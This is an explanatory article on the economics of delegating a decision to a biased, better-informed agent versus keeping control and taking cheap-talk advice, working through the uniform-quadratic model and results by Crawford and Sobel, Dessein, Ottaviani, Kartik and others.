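# Delegating to a better-informed agent or keeping the decision: biased advice, random bias and AI advisers

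## What is the choice between delegating and keeping control?

In economics and political science, delegation means giving a decision to someone who knows more about it. The principal is the party who initially holds the right to decide, and the agent is the better-informed party. If the two wanted the same thing, the principal would hand over the decision. Usually they want somewhat different things, so she has to choose between letting the agent make an informed decision that favors what the agent wants and making the decision herself, using advice she cannot check.

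A small investor, for example, has to decide what share of her wealth to put into a risky fund. The right share depends on the fund's expected return, which her financial adviser knows and she does not. The adviser has some reason to serve her well, since satisfied clients come back and bad publicity hurts. But the fund company also pays the adviser a commission on every pound invested, so if the right share for her is 50%, the adviser may prefer 60%. Ottaviani (2000) built a model around this case in *The Economics of Advice*.

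The investor can listen to the adviser and then choose the share herself. She can also sign the money over and let the adviser choose, either freely or with a limit, such as no more than 70% in the fund.

Many other relationships have the same structure. A manager decides on a project that a worker understands better. A legislature considers a bill prepared by a specialist committee. Under what American political scientists call an open rule, the full chamber hears the committee and then writes whatever policy it likes. Under a closed rule, it can only choose between the committee's proposal and the status quo. Ottaviani compares the open rule to advice and the closed rule to delegation. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) also applies the theory to legislative rules, and to a regulator facing a monopolist with private information.

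### The model

Most of the results on this question come from one small model, or have their simplest form in it. The agent knows a fact that the principal does not, called the state and written x. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely before anyone learns anything. Someone then takes an action, a, also a number. In the investor's case, the action is the share of wealth that goes into the fund, and the state is the share that would be best for her.

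The principal wants the action to equal the state, and her loss is the squared distance between them:

principal's loss = (a − x)²

The agent would like the action to be higher than that by a fixed amount b, the bias:

agent's loss = (a − x − b)²

With b = 0.1 and a state of 0.5, the principal's favourite action is 0.5 and the agent's is 0.6. Economists call this setup the uniform-quadratic model, "uniform" because the state is evenly spread and "quadratic" because losses are squared distances. We compare arrangements by the principal's expected loss, which is her loss averaged over all possible states.

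The loss is the square of the miss, so doubling a miss quadruples the loss. A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a miss of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. A principal who is always off by 0.1 therefore loses 0.01 on average, while one who is exactly right half of the time and off by 0.2 the other half loses 0.02, although the average distance is the same. This favours an agent whose errors are steady over one who is occasionally far off.

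Ottaviani shows that a commission gives an adviser a bias that is the same in every state. Suppose the adviser puts a weight w on the investor's welfare and earns a commission at rate k on the amount invested. With the investor's risk aversion and the fund's riskiness both set to 1 for simplicity, investing y more than is best for her lowers her welfare by y²/2. The adviser gains ky in extra commission but loses wy²/2 from the investor's lower welfare. The net gain is greatest at y = k/w in every state, so the bias is b = k/w. A commission of 5% and a weight of one half give b = 0.1. The bias grows with the commission and shrinks as the adviser cares more about the investor. The formula is useful because it ties the bias to the commission, which a regulator can observe and change.

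The model also assumes that the agent knows the state exactly, that the principal knows only that all states are equally likely, and that both know b. These assumptions keep the algebra simple enough to derive an explicit loss for each arrangement and compare them. The basic model does not cover, for example, an investor who does not know that her adviser earns a commission.

### Three arrangements

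The arrangements differ in who acts last and in what the principal must promise beforehand.

| Arrangement | Order of moves | What the principal must bind herself to |
|---|---|---|
| Retained control | The agent sees the state and sends a message. The principal reads it and picks the action. | Nothing |
| Full delegation | The principal gives up the decision. The agent sees the state and picks any action at all. | Leaving the agent's choice alone |
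| Restricted delegation | The principal names the actions she will allow. The agent sees the state and picks one of them. | Leaving the agent's choice alone, and keeping to the limits she named |

If the principal keeps control, the agent's messages are cheap talk: they bind nobody, the principal cannot check them, and sending them does not in itself change either party's payoff. MIT OpenCourseWare's game theory lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), call such messages "payoff-irrelevant", since they affect how well either party does only through the action the principal then takes. The notes add that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. (In an equilibrium, neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.) If the principal expects noise, the agent has no reason to send anything else. Advice may be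 more useful than this when the two parties' interests overlap enough, but that is not guaranteed.

The last column of the table is about commitment, the principal's ability to bind herself beforehand to a rule that she may later want to break. Full delegation requires it. Suppose that b is 0.1 and the agent, free to choose, picks 0.6. The principal knows b, so she can work out that the state is 0.5 and would like to change the action to 0.5. If she can, the agent will foresee the correction and allow for it when choosing, so the choice becomes a message to her, as it is when the agent only gives advice. Delegation differs from advice only when the principal cannot, or will not, reverse the choice. An investor who signs her money over but can cancel any order before it goes through has therefore kept control. Ottaviani describes handing over the decision as a simple and credible way for the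 principal to commit to actions that she would not take afterwards.

Without payments, a principal who can commit to any rule gains nothing from a scheme more complicated than a list of allowed actions. Suppose she announces a formula that turns the agent's report into an action. The agent, who knows the formula and the state, will send whichever report leads to the action that suits the agent best. The principal could get the same result by listing the actions the formula can produce and letting the agent choose among them. Alonso and Matouschek can therefore reduce the whole contracting problem to the choice of a set of permitted decisions.

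### Two benchmark losses

Suppose the principal decides with no information. Her best action is the middle of the range, 1/2, and her expected loss is the average of (1/2 − x)² over all states from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Choosing any other fixed action c adds (c − 1/2)² to the loss. Since she can always ignore the agent and choose 1/2, no arrangement with an expected loss above 1/12 is worth accepting.

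If she delegates fully, the agent picks x + b in every state, which misses her favourite action by exactly b, so her expected loss is b². (The agent may go above 1 in high states. For the investor, that would mean borrowing to buy more of the fund.) The loss is small for modest biases: 0.0025 when b is 0.05, 0.01 when b is 0.1 and 0.04 when b is 0.2. It reaches 1/12, her expected loss from deciding blind, when b is about 0.289. Even when the agent wants to overshoot by a fifth of the whole range, her expected loss from delegating is less than half of what it would be if she decided blind.

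Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the manager's problem as a trade-off between a loss of control and a loss of information, an idea they credit to Jensen and Meckling (1992). When the manager delegates, the loss is one of control, because the worker uses everything they know but makes a different choice than the manager would with the same knowledge. When the manager keeps the decision, information is lost, because a worker with different aims is careful about what to say and the manager doesn't learn everything the worker knows.

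In the uniform-quadratic model, the loss of information can be separated from the loss of control. Under any arrangement, the average squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance of the miss, which measures how much the miss changes from one state to another. A principal who decides without knowing the state is too high as often as she is too low, so her average miss is zero. Her whole loss of 1/12 is variance, and it comes from the loss of information. Under full delegation, the miss is b in every state, so the variance is zero and the whole loss of b² comes from the loss of control.

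When the principal keeps control and takes advice, her loss comes from missing information. If she interprets the messages correctly, she picks the average of the states consistent with what she heard, so her decisions are neither too high nor too low on average. Her loss is the uncertainty that remains after the advice, which is between zero and 1/12. It cannot be zero when b is above zero, because the agent would report x + b if she took every report at face value. Restricted delegation combines losses from bias and from missing information. In the states where the investor's 70% cap stops the adviser from going higher, the adviser makes the same choice whatever the state, so some information goes unused. But the adviser also overshoots by less than b in those states, or falls short, which brings the average miss over all states below b.

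The principal's ignorance also hurts the agent. If the principal decides without knowing the state, the agent's expected loss is 1/12 + b². That loss would be b² if she knew the state and chose the action she preferred, and zero if the agent decided. Both parties therefore gain when the decision uses the agent's knowledge, and they disagree only about the fixed amount b. Without this shared interest, there would be no reason to expect useful advice.

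### Why the principal does not simply pay for the truth

The adviser exaggerates because he benefits from a larger investment, so an obvious remedy is for the investor to pay more for low recommendations than for high ones. Most of the literature rules out such payments. Alonso and Matouschek assume that the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent reports or does. That is plainly realistic in some settings, since a legislature does not pay its committees according to what they recommend. Ottaviani thinks the assumption is less natural in finance, where experts are often paid according to what they recommend, and calculates how much the investor would have to pay for truthful advice.

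The calculation measures payments in the same units as losses. If the agent reports the state truthfully and the principal acts on the report, the agent's loss is b². Exaggerating by a small amount y changes that loss to (b − y)², which is lower by about 2by. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the payment has to fall by 2b for each unit increase in the reported state. If the agent can never owe the principal money, the cheapest schedule that does this pays 2b(1 − x) for a report of x. The payment is 2b for a report of 0, nothing for a report of 1, and b on average.

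With b = 0.1, the principal would pay 0.1 on average for the whole truth, which is more than she would lose by delegating fully (0.01) or by deciding without information (0.083). Buying the whole truth is worse for her than letting the agent decide whenever the bias is below 1, because b is then larger than b². Delegating and attaching a payment to the action chosen doesn't help either. Ottaviani considers payments that are linear in the action and never negative, and finds that the best payment is zero for biases below 1/2.

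The result reverses if the agent can pay the principal. An agent who signs the contract before seeing the state would pay up to 1/12 on average to keep the principal from deciding without information. A principal who can collect this payment learns the full truth and also makes a profit of 1/12. The assumption of no payments therefore matters little unless the agent can be made to pay, in which case it determines the result. It fits an employee or a committee better than a wealthy firm bidding for a contract.

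### Where the question came from

Two lines of research began with opposite assumptions about commitment. In a chapter of his 1977 Stanford dissertation, Bengt Holmström assumed that the principal can commit herself, and asked which actions she should let the agent take. He published a revised version in 1984 as *On the Theory of Delegation*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, assumed that she cannot commit herself. In their model, a Sender reports to a Receiver, who then takes the action that is best for her given the report. They found that the Sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey had studied the case without commitment in a 1980 discussion paper.

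The two lines of research were always closely linked. Holmström's paper and Crawford and Sobel's cite each other, and both use the uniform-quadratic model as an example. Still, it was not until *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that Wouter Dessein compared full delegation with cheap talk and asked when a principal does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice.

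## How much does a biased agent's advice reveal?

An investor who keeps the decision cannot simply take her adviser's word, because an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would say 60% when the right share is 50%. If she subtracts 10 points, he has to say 70% to get his 60%, and if she subtracts 20, he says 80%. Whatever rule she uses to infer the right share from his number, he does better by giving the number that leads her to a share 10 points higher.

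The same argument rules out exact advice, however the messages are worded. If the principal could infer the exact state from the message over some range of states, an agent that observed a state inside that range would send the message for a slightly higher one and get an action closer to the one it prefers.

### Why a range can be credible

Now suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high". He can no longer exaggerate by a few points. Saying "high" raises the investment a lot, perhaps well past the share he wants, so he is willing to say "low" when the right share is small enough.

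Suppose the adviser always wants the investor to invest 10 percentage points more than the right share, and she at first takes "low" to mean that the right share is below 50% and "high" that it is above. She then invests 25% after "low" and 75% after "high", the middle of each range. The adviser picks whichever is closer to the share he wants, so he says "high" when the right share is above 40%. Once she realises this, she invests 20% or 70%. The halfway point between her two investments drops from 50% to 45%, so he now says "high" when the right share is above 35%. The boundary then moves to 32.5% and 31.25%, and settles at 30%. There she invests 15% or 65%. The halfway point is 40%, which is exactly what the adviser wants when the right share is 30%, so he is indifferent at the boundary and neither of them gains by changing anything.

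The principal chooses the middle of a range of length L, so her average squared error is L²/12. The state falls in the lower range with probability 0.3 and in the upper one with probability 0.7, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, her expected loss would be about 0.083.

The lower range is much shorter than the upper one. An adviser who earns commission on the fund and still says "low" is speaking against his own interest, and his client learns a good deal from it. From "high" she learns only that the share is somewhere between 30% and 100%. The wording is arbitrary. If he said "68%" whenever the share was above 30%, she would still learn only the range.

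### How many ranges fit

With a smaller bias the agent can credibly distinguish more than two ranges. Take two neighbouring ranges that meet at a boundary t, the lower of length L and the upper of length M. The principal's two actions are the midpoints, t − L/2 and t + M/2. An agent whose state is exactly t has to be indifferent between them, so its favourite action, t + b, must lie halfway:

t + b = t + (M − L)/4, and therefore M = L + 4b

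Each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If the lowest of N ranges has length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must fill the whole interval from 0 to 1:

Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, N ranges are possible only when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 with two ranges and 1.2 with three, so the adviser can distinguish at most two ranges.

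The loss follows from the lengths. Counting from the bottom, range number i has length 1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1). Adding up length cubed over 12 for all N ranges gives

principal's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N ranges were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their being unequal, as they must be for the advice to be credible. With b = 0.1 and N = 2, the two terms are 0.021 and 0.010.

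| Bias | Most ranges possible | Shortest range | Longest range | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

With b = 0.05, the boundaries between ranges are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the principal chooses about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At b = 1/4, the lower of two ranges has zero length. At this bias or any larger one, the agent would claim "high" in every state, so the principal learns nothing, even though the principal and agent still agree that the action should rise with the state. For small biases, the largest possible number of ranges, N, is close to 1/√(2b), which makes each of the two terms in the loss about b/6 and the total roughly b/3.

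The division into ranges also holds without evenly spread states or squared losses. Crawford and Sobel proved it for a wide class of preferences, although the lengths usually have no simple formula in the general case. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to those statements and a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

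### Which equilibrium to expect

The formula for N gives the maximum number of ranges. There is also an equilibrium with each smaller number, down to the single range of the babbling equilibrium. With b = 0.05, her loss is 0.083 if she ignores the advice, 0.023 with two ranges (cut at 0.4) and 0.016 with three. The value of advice therefore depends on which equilibrium occurs.

Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most ranges. One reason is that Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that this equilibrium is the best one for both parties before the agent learns the state. In the uniform-quadratic model, the principal's decisions are right on average, so the agent's expected loss is always the principal's plus b², and both rank the equilibria in the same order.

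That agreement can end once the agent knows the state. Suppose b is 0.1 and the right share is 40%, so the adviser wants the investor to choose 50%. He would prefer that she ignore him in this state, because she would then invest 50%, whereas in the equilibrium with two ranges she invests 65%.

A second argument concerns the agent in the lowest state, who has the least to hide. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel asked whether this agent would gain by proving the state to the principal. If so, the equilibrium is suspect, because the agent has a reason to depart from it. With b = 0.1 and a principal who ignores advice, the agent in state 0 wants an action of 0.1 and gets 0.5. Proving the state would bring the action to 0, which misses by only 0.1. With two ranges, the agent gets 0.15, which misses by 0.05, and so has no reason to prove the state. In the uniform-quadratic model, an equilibrium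 fails the test whenever its lowest range is longer than 4b, which is exactly when one more range would fit below it. So only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes.

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach the same equilibrium from an assumption about language. They assume that both parties already share an ordering of messages, that the agent never sends a lower message in a higher state, and that the principal never responds to a higher message with a lower action.

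Their simplest example shows why the order matters. The state is high or low with equal probability, and both players earn 2 if the action matches the state and nothing otherwise. Even with no conflict, random messages and random responses can form an equilibrium, and the standard tests for implausible equilibria do not remove it. Once "high" cannot mean low, the useless strategies can be discarded, because reporting the state is never worse for the sender than always saying the same thing, and is better against a receiver who responds to the messages.

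The argument takes more rounds when there is a conflict of interest. If the adviser with a bias of 0.1 starts by always saying "high", an unexpected "low" can only stand for the very lowest state under the shared order. The investor would therefore choose a share of 0 after "low" and 50% after "high". The midpoint is 25%, so the adviser, given his bias, now prefers to say "low" whenever the right share is below 15%. As the two adjust to each other, this boundary rises to 22.5%, then 26.25%, and approaches 30%. If he instead starts by always saying "low", the boundary falls to 65%, then 47.5%, and approaches the same limit. Gordon and colleagues show that two such sequences, one from the highest strategies and one from the lowest, bound every other sequence of best responses. If the parties have more messages available than they need, an agent with an upward bias ends up using only the highest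 ones and leaves messages such as "very low" unused.

I put some weight on these arguments, but they depend on how the investor interprets an unexpected "low". If she treats it as noise, like everything else the adviser says, he has no reason to use it honestly, and the equilibrium in which his advice is useless survives. The proof also requires that raising the first boundary raises all the later ones, a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic model satisfies. In models that don't satisfy it, the end point of the adjustment can depend on its starting point.

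### When interests nearly coincide

The principal's loss is about b/3 for small b, so it goes to zero as the bias does. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full revelation as the two parties' preferences converge. Agastya, Chakraborty and Bag (2015), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, showed that revelation is almost full in Crawford and Sobel's general model when preferences are close.

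Advice becomes precise only slowly as the bias shrinks, though. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, worked out how vague the advice is in each state when the bias is small. With evenly spread states and a constant upward bias b, the range containing state x is about √(8bx) long. For b = 0.01 and x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.2, twenty times the bias (the exact length is 0.183). Cutting the bias to a hundredth only cuts the ranges to about a tenth of their length.

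Some reductions in bias make advice less precise. Neighbouring ranges differ in length by 4b, which has the same sign as the bias, so ranges get longer going up where the agent wants more than the principal, and shorter where the agent wants less. An adviser might want all his clients to hold about half of their wealth in the fund, and push cautious clients up as hard as he pushes bold ones down. The ranges then grow towards the middle and shrink again towards the top. If a regulator removes only the downward push, the ranges stop shrinking, and advice to the bold clients becomes vaguer. In Dilmé's example, replacing a central banker with someone equally tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation may worsen communication with the private sector and leave everyone worse off.

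Close preferences are not always enough for talk to work. *Failure of communication despite close preferences* (Spector, 2002) describes a class of games in which talk may fail even though preferences are very close. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) gives a simple example. The two parties have the same favourite action in every state, so the bias is zero, but they disagree about which mistakes are worse. For instance, the principal might dislike overshoots and undershoots equally, while the agent thinks an overshoot is half as bad as an undershoot of the same size. Losses in this example are proportional to the distance from the right action, not to its square.

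At the boundary between two ranges, this agent is indifferent when the higher action is twice as far away as the lower one. The principal still picks the midpoint of each range, so each range has to be twice as long as the one below it. The top range therefore covers at least half of all states, however many ranges there are. Even with infinitely many ranges, the principal's average error is 1/12, a third of the 1/4 she would have with no advice.

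If the agent observes the state perfectly and the bias is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium with full honesty. If the agent's view of the state is slightly blurred, the agent and the decision-maker no longer quite agree after each observation, because an agent who fears undershooting wants to round up. With a blur of ε on either side, this agent prefers an action ε/3 higher than the decision-maker does. That small disagreement rules out exact reports, and what remains is close to the lopsided ranges. A tiny bias has the same effect.

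The two sets of results differ because Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that losses are smooth around the favourite action, while the skewed case does not. With smooth losses, a very small overshoot and an equally small undershoot cause about the same loss, even if large ones do not, and neighbouring ranges differ by a fixed small step. In the skewed case, the loss has a kink at the favourite action, so the two directions differ however small the mistake, and neighbouring ranges differ by a fixed ratio. Dilmé (2023) showed that, for agents with no bias, communication approaches full revelation as the number of messages grows if and only if the two parties have the same relative aversion to small mistakes upward and downward.

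How much this matters in practice depends on whether real losses have kinks. Some plausibly do, such as the political cost of missing a spending target when one party punishes any overspending and another punishes any shortfall. One implication, according to Dilmé's 2018 paper, is that a prime minister may do better with ministers who want different policies but fear the same kind of error than with ministers who share a target but fear opposite errors.

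### When lying has a cost

In practice, agents often have reasons not to lie. An auditor may catch them, falsifying accounts takes work, and some people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. Messages now have literal meanings, so an agent can exaggerate.

In the equilibria he studies, almost every agent exaggerates, but the principal expects this and discounts the claims, so she is not fooled on average. Agents exaggerate anyway because an honest report would get the same discount. The principal can work out the exact state from an inflated claim when the state is low, but not when it is among the highest, because agents there have too little room at the top of the scale to exaggerate in proportion.

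In the uniform-quadratic model, lying can be assumed to lower the agent's payoff by k times the square of the exaggeration. Raising his claim slightly raises the action by about the same amount. Per unit, this gains him 2b and loses him 2k times his current exaggeration, so he stops when the exaggeration reaches b/k. The exaggeration is zero in the lowest state and rises quickly to this level in higher states. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, an adviser who knows that the right share is 50% says 60%, and the investor subtracts 10 points. This time the discount holds, because the adviser would lose more than he gained by adding another 10 points.

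The adviser cannot claim more than 100%, which limits how far he can exaggerate when the true share is high. In one equilibrium, he claims 100% whenever the share falls in a top range of length s. At the bottom of that range, if his claim reveals the share, he loses 0.1² from the investor's action and 0.1² from the lie. If he claims 100% instead, he loses (s/2 − 0.1)² from the action and s² from the lie. The total losses are equal when s is about 0.14, so the investor learns the exact share whenever it is below about 86%. Her expected loss is s³/12, or about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when lying carries no penalty.

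A weight of k = 1 is a heavy penalty, since a lie hurts the agent as much as a decision that misses the agent's preferred one by the same amount. As k falls towards zero, the agent makes the same claim in more states, and the claims become extremely inflated. As k grows without limit, the claims approach the truth.

In *De-biasing strategic communication*, Gesche (2021) studies senders who have lying costs and must disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure often makes their messages both more informative and more biased. Receivers who correct for the bias gain from disclosure, while those who take the messages at face value lose.

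Lying costs also change how advice compares with delegation. In the uniform-quadratic case, Kartik finds that if the cost of lying is not too small, keeping control and taking advice can be better than delegating, whatever the size of the bias.

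## When does handing over the decision beat asking for advice?

Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that when a better-informed agent can lie without penalty, a principal does better to let the agent decide than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her own uncertainty. The result is especially strong in the uniform-quadratic model, where full delegation is better for the principal whenever advice would carry any information at all.

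### The proof

With N ranges, advice leaves the principal with a loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Full delegation leaves her with b². The difference is

loss with advice − loss with delegation = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3

Advice is informative only if N is at least 2. In that case, the first term is positive and the second is at least zero, so advice is worse than handing over the decision. With exactly two ranges (N = 2), the second term is zero and the gap is 1/48, or about 0.021, regardless of the bias.

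If the bias is too large for the agent's advice to distinguish even two ranges, a principal who keeps control must decide without the agent's information. Delegation is still better for her up to a bias of 1/√12, or about 0.289. Above that, she should keep the decision and ignore the agent.

| Bias | Loss with retained control | Loss with full delegation | Better for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
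| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.01 | Delegate |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | Delegate |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.09 | Keep control |

An adviser with a bias of 0.25 would say "high" in every state, so his advice is worthless. Surprisingly, the row for 0.25 shows that the investor still does better by letting him choose. Ottaviani points out that this holds for every bias between 1/4 and 0.289. The adviser hides what he knows only because the investor would use it to make a choice he likes less, so he uses all of his information when he makes the decision himself.

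The agent always gains from delegation, so below 0.289 both parties would agree to it beforehand. Above 0.289, the agent still wants to make the decision, but the principal has good reason to refuse.

### Why advice is so costly when the bias is small

When the bias b is small, the loss from advice is about b/3, while the loss from delegation is b². At b = 0.01, these losses are 0.0033 and 0.0001, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The ratio keeps growing as the bias shrinks because the loss from delegation falls faster.

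As the bias falls, the ranges shrink only with its square root, and so does the principal's typical error when she takes advice. If she lets the agent decide, the action differs from her favorite by the bias itself. At a bias of b = 0.01, the typical error is about 0.06 with advice and 0.01 with delegation.

Delegation is also better for the principal in every range except possibly the lowest. A range of length L gives an average loss of L²/12, which is more than the b² from delegating once L exceeds about 3.5b. Each range is 4b longer than the one below it, so every range except the lowest is longer than 4b. With b = 0.1, an investor who hears "low" knows that the right share is below 30%, and her expected loss is 0.0075, a little less than the 0.01 from delegating. But she hears "low" only three times in ten, and her expected loss when she hears "high" is 0.041.

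Ottaviani considers naive investors, who take the recommended share at face value. If the adviser knows that all his clients are naive, he recommends his own favorite share and each client loses b², the same as if she had let him decide. With b = 0.1, that loss is 0.01. Clients who interpret his advice correctly lose more, 0.031, because the adviser knows that they will do so.

Trusting an adviser is a good substitute for delegation only if the adviser expects trust, so being naive is less attractive when he cannot tell naive clients from sophisticated ones. If a fraction p of his clients are sophisticated, there is an equilibrium in which he recommends x + b/(1 − p). With b = 0.1 and half the clients sophisticated, he overstates x by 0.2. The sophisticated clients subtract the 0.2 and lose nothing, while the naive ones lose 0.04 each.

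### How uncertain does the principal have to be?

The threshold of 0.289 applies when the state is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the state is spread evenly over an interval of width W, all distances scale with W, so delegation is better until b reaches W/√12.

That number is the standard deviation of the state, a measure of how widely it varies. With squared losses, a principal who decides blind has an expected loss equal to the variance of the state, and one who delegates loses b², whether or not the state is evenly spread. So delegating beats deciding blind exactly when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the state.

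Suppose the investor has done some reading and is sure that the right share lies between 40% and 60%. W is now 0.2 and the threshold is 0.058. If she picks 50% without asking anyone, she loses 0.0033. If she lets the adviser with a bias of 0.1 decide, she still loses 0.01, so she should now keep the decision. His knowledge is worth less to her now that she knows more. His advice wouldn't help either, since informative advice now requires a bias below W/4, or 0.05.

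The variance alone does not show that delegation beats informative advice. According to Ottaviani, Dessein proved that it does for a general class of distributions and of symmetric losses, provided the bias is small enough. The theorem concerns a state that can vary continuously, which makes small exaggerations tempting. If the right share could only be 20% or 80%, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would have no reason to lie. When the truth is 20%, he wants 30%, which is much closer to 20% than to 80%. His advice would be fully honest, so the investor would lose nothing by keeping control, while delegating would still give her a loss of 0.01.

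### Handing the decision to someone in between

The principal may also be able to give the decision to a third person, whose preferences lie between hers and the agent's. This intermediary knows no more than she does, so has to ask the agent for advice. The 2000 working version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* says this is meant to limit the loss of control under delegation while preserving enough communication.

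Let the intermediary have a bias of m, between 0 and b. The agent now talks to someone who disagrees with it only by b − m, so it reveals more than it would tell the principal. The intermediary then adds m to every decision. The principal's loss is m² plus the loss from advice at a bias of b − m. If the advice has two ranges, the total is

m² + (b − m)² + 1/48

which is smallest when the intermediary stands halfway, at m = b/2. The principal's loss is then b²/2 + 1/48.

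When the adviser's bias b is 0.3, he would tell the investor nothing, and he is too biased for her to let him decide. If she instead lets an intermediary with a bias of 0.15 decide, the adviser disagrees with the intermediary by only 0.15 and can credibly tell him whether the right share is below or above 20%. The intermediary then invests 25% or 75%, each 15 points above the middle of the reported range. If the right share is exactly 20%, the adviser wants 50%, halfway between the two investments, so he has no reason to misreport. The investor's expected loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if she decided alone and 0.09 if the adviser decided.

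An intermediary is useful only when the agent's bias, b, is between 1/6 and about 0.354. Giving the decision to someone less biased than the agent by a small amount d reduces the loss from bias by about 2bd but adds about d/3 in lost information. The gain is larger only if b is above 1/6, so below that the principal should delegate directly to the agent. With the best intermediary, the loss is b²/2 + 1/48, which exceeds 1/12, the loss with no help at all, once b is above about 0.354.

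The gain also depends on choosing an intermediary whose bias is known to both the principal and the agent, and whom the principal cannot overrule. If the principal can overrule the intermediary, the agent will speak as guardedly as when advising the principal directly. A division head who sits between headquarters and a project team may meet these conditions, but someone whom headquarters can instruct at any moment does not.

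### Keeping a veto

A principal can compromise by keeping a veto. The agent proposes an action, and the principal either approves it or falls back on a default, as a legislature does under a closed rule. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

A veto does harm because the agent changes its proposals to avoid being vetoed. Let b be 0.1 and the default be 1/2, the action the principal would choose without knowing the state. Suppose the agent proposed its favorite action in every state. If it proposed 0.65, the principal would infer that the state is 0.55 and veto the proposal, because the default is closer to 0.55 than the proposal is. An agent in state 0.7, which wants 0.8, does not benefit from a veto that lowers the action to 0.5. But if the principal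 approves modest increases over the default, agents in states just above the default will propose them too, and she will want to refuse.

In one equilibrium, the agent gets its favorite action when the state is below 0.4 or above 0.8. When the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result is the default, 0.5. When the state is between 0.6 and 0.8, the agent proposes 0.9, which is more than it wants, because the principal would veto anything between 0.5 and 0.9. She approves 0.9 because the average state when the agent proposes it is 0.7, which is as far from 0.9 as from 0.5.

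The veto helps her around the default, where her average loss falls from b² to b²/3. In the states where the agent overshoots to win approval, her average loss rises to 13b²/3. Both stretches are 2b wide, so her total loss is b² + 16b³/3. With b = 0.1 that is 0.0153, about 1.5 times her loss under full delegation and about half her loss from taking advice.

When b = 0.3, the principal is better off with a veto than with full delegation. Full delegation gives her an average loss of 0.09, but if she can always fall back on 1/2, she can keep her average loss to at most 1/12, or about 0.083.

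These results depend on what the agent proposes and on what happens after a refusal. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007) describes a case in which a veto is better than delegation for any feasible difference in preferences. The agent proposes investments and would carry out even the poor ones if nobody could stop him. The threat of a veto leads him to drop those. If poor projects are common enough, this gain outweighs the distortion in the other projects. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) also cites a more general result by Tymofiy Mylovanov, who showed that a principal can reach her best outcome through a veto if she chooses the default carefully. The veto in the example above does badly partly because its default is a reasonable action, which tempts the principal to use it.

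### Yes-or-no decisions

So far the principal could choose any number. Many real decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or publish a paper, have only two options. For these decisions, delegation has no advantage over advice.

A project is worth v to the principal, where v is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The agent knows v and wants the project to go ahead whenever v + b is positive. If the agent decides, it accepts the project whenever v is greater than −b.

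Suppose instead that the principal keeps the decision and the agent recommends acceptance in exactly the same cases. The projects it recommends are worth between −b and 1. Their average value is (1 − b)/2, which is positive for any b below 1, so she accepts them. The projects it advises against are worth less than −b, so she rejects them. She follows the advice every time, and the outcome is the same as if she had given the decision away.

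With b = 0.5, a third of the recommended projects are bad for her. She knows this but cannot reject only the bad ones, because she does not know which they are. The recommended projects are worth 0.25 to her on average, and refusing them all would give her zero. Averaged over all projects, including those the agent turns down, she gains (1 − b²)/4, or about 0.19, compared with 0.25 if she could observe v herself.

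The investor could respond to an inflated recommendation by investing less, so her adviser became vague. A principal who can only say yes or no cannot scale the proposal down, so the agent has no reason to be vague. Garfagnini and colleagues point out that with two options, the decision is biased towards the agent's preference even though the principal makes it, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model it is right on average.

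In their own, somewhat richer model, the project is either good or bad, the agent has only a noisy signal of which, and the agent earns an extra benefit when a good project goes ahead. They find that advice and delegation give the same outcome whenever advice is informative. Keeping control is strictly better when advice is uninformative, which happens when the principal would reject the project based on what she already knows and the agent's bias is above a critical level.

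This case arises, for example, when v ranges from −2 to 1 and the agent has a bias of 1.5. The agent would accept every project worth more than −1.5, and those projects are worth −0.25 on average. A principal who kept the decision would reject them all and lose nothing, while one who had delegated would have to accept them.

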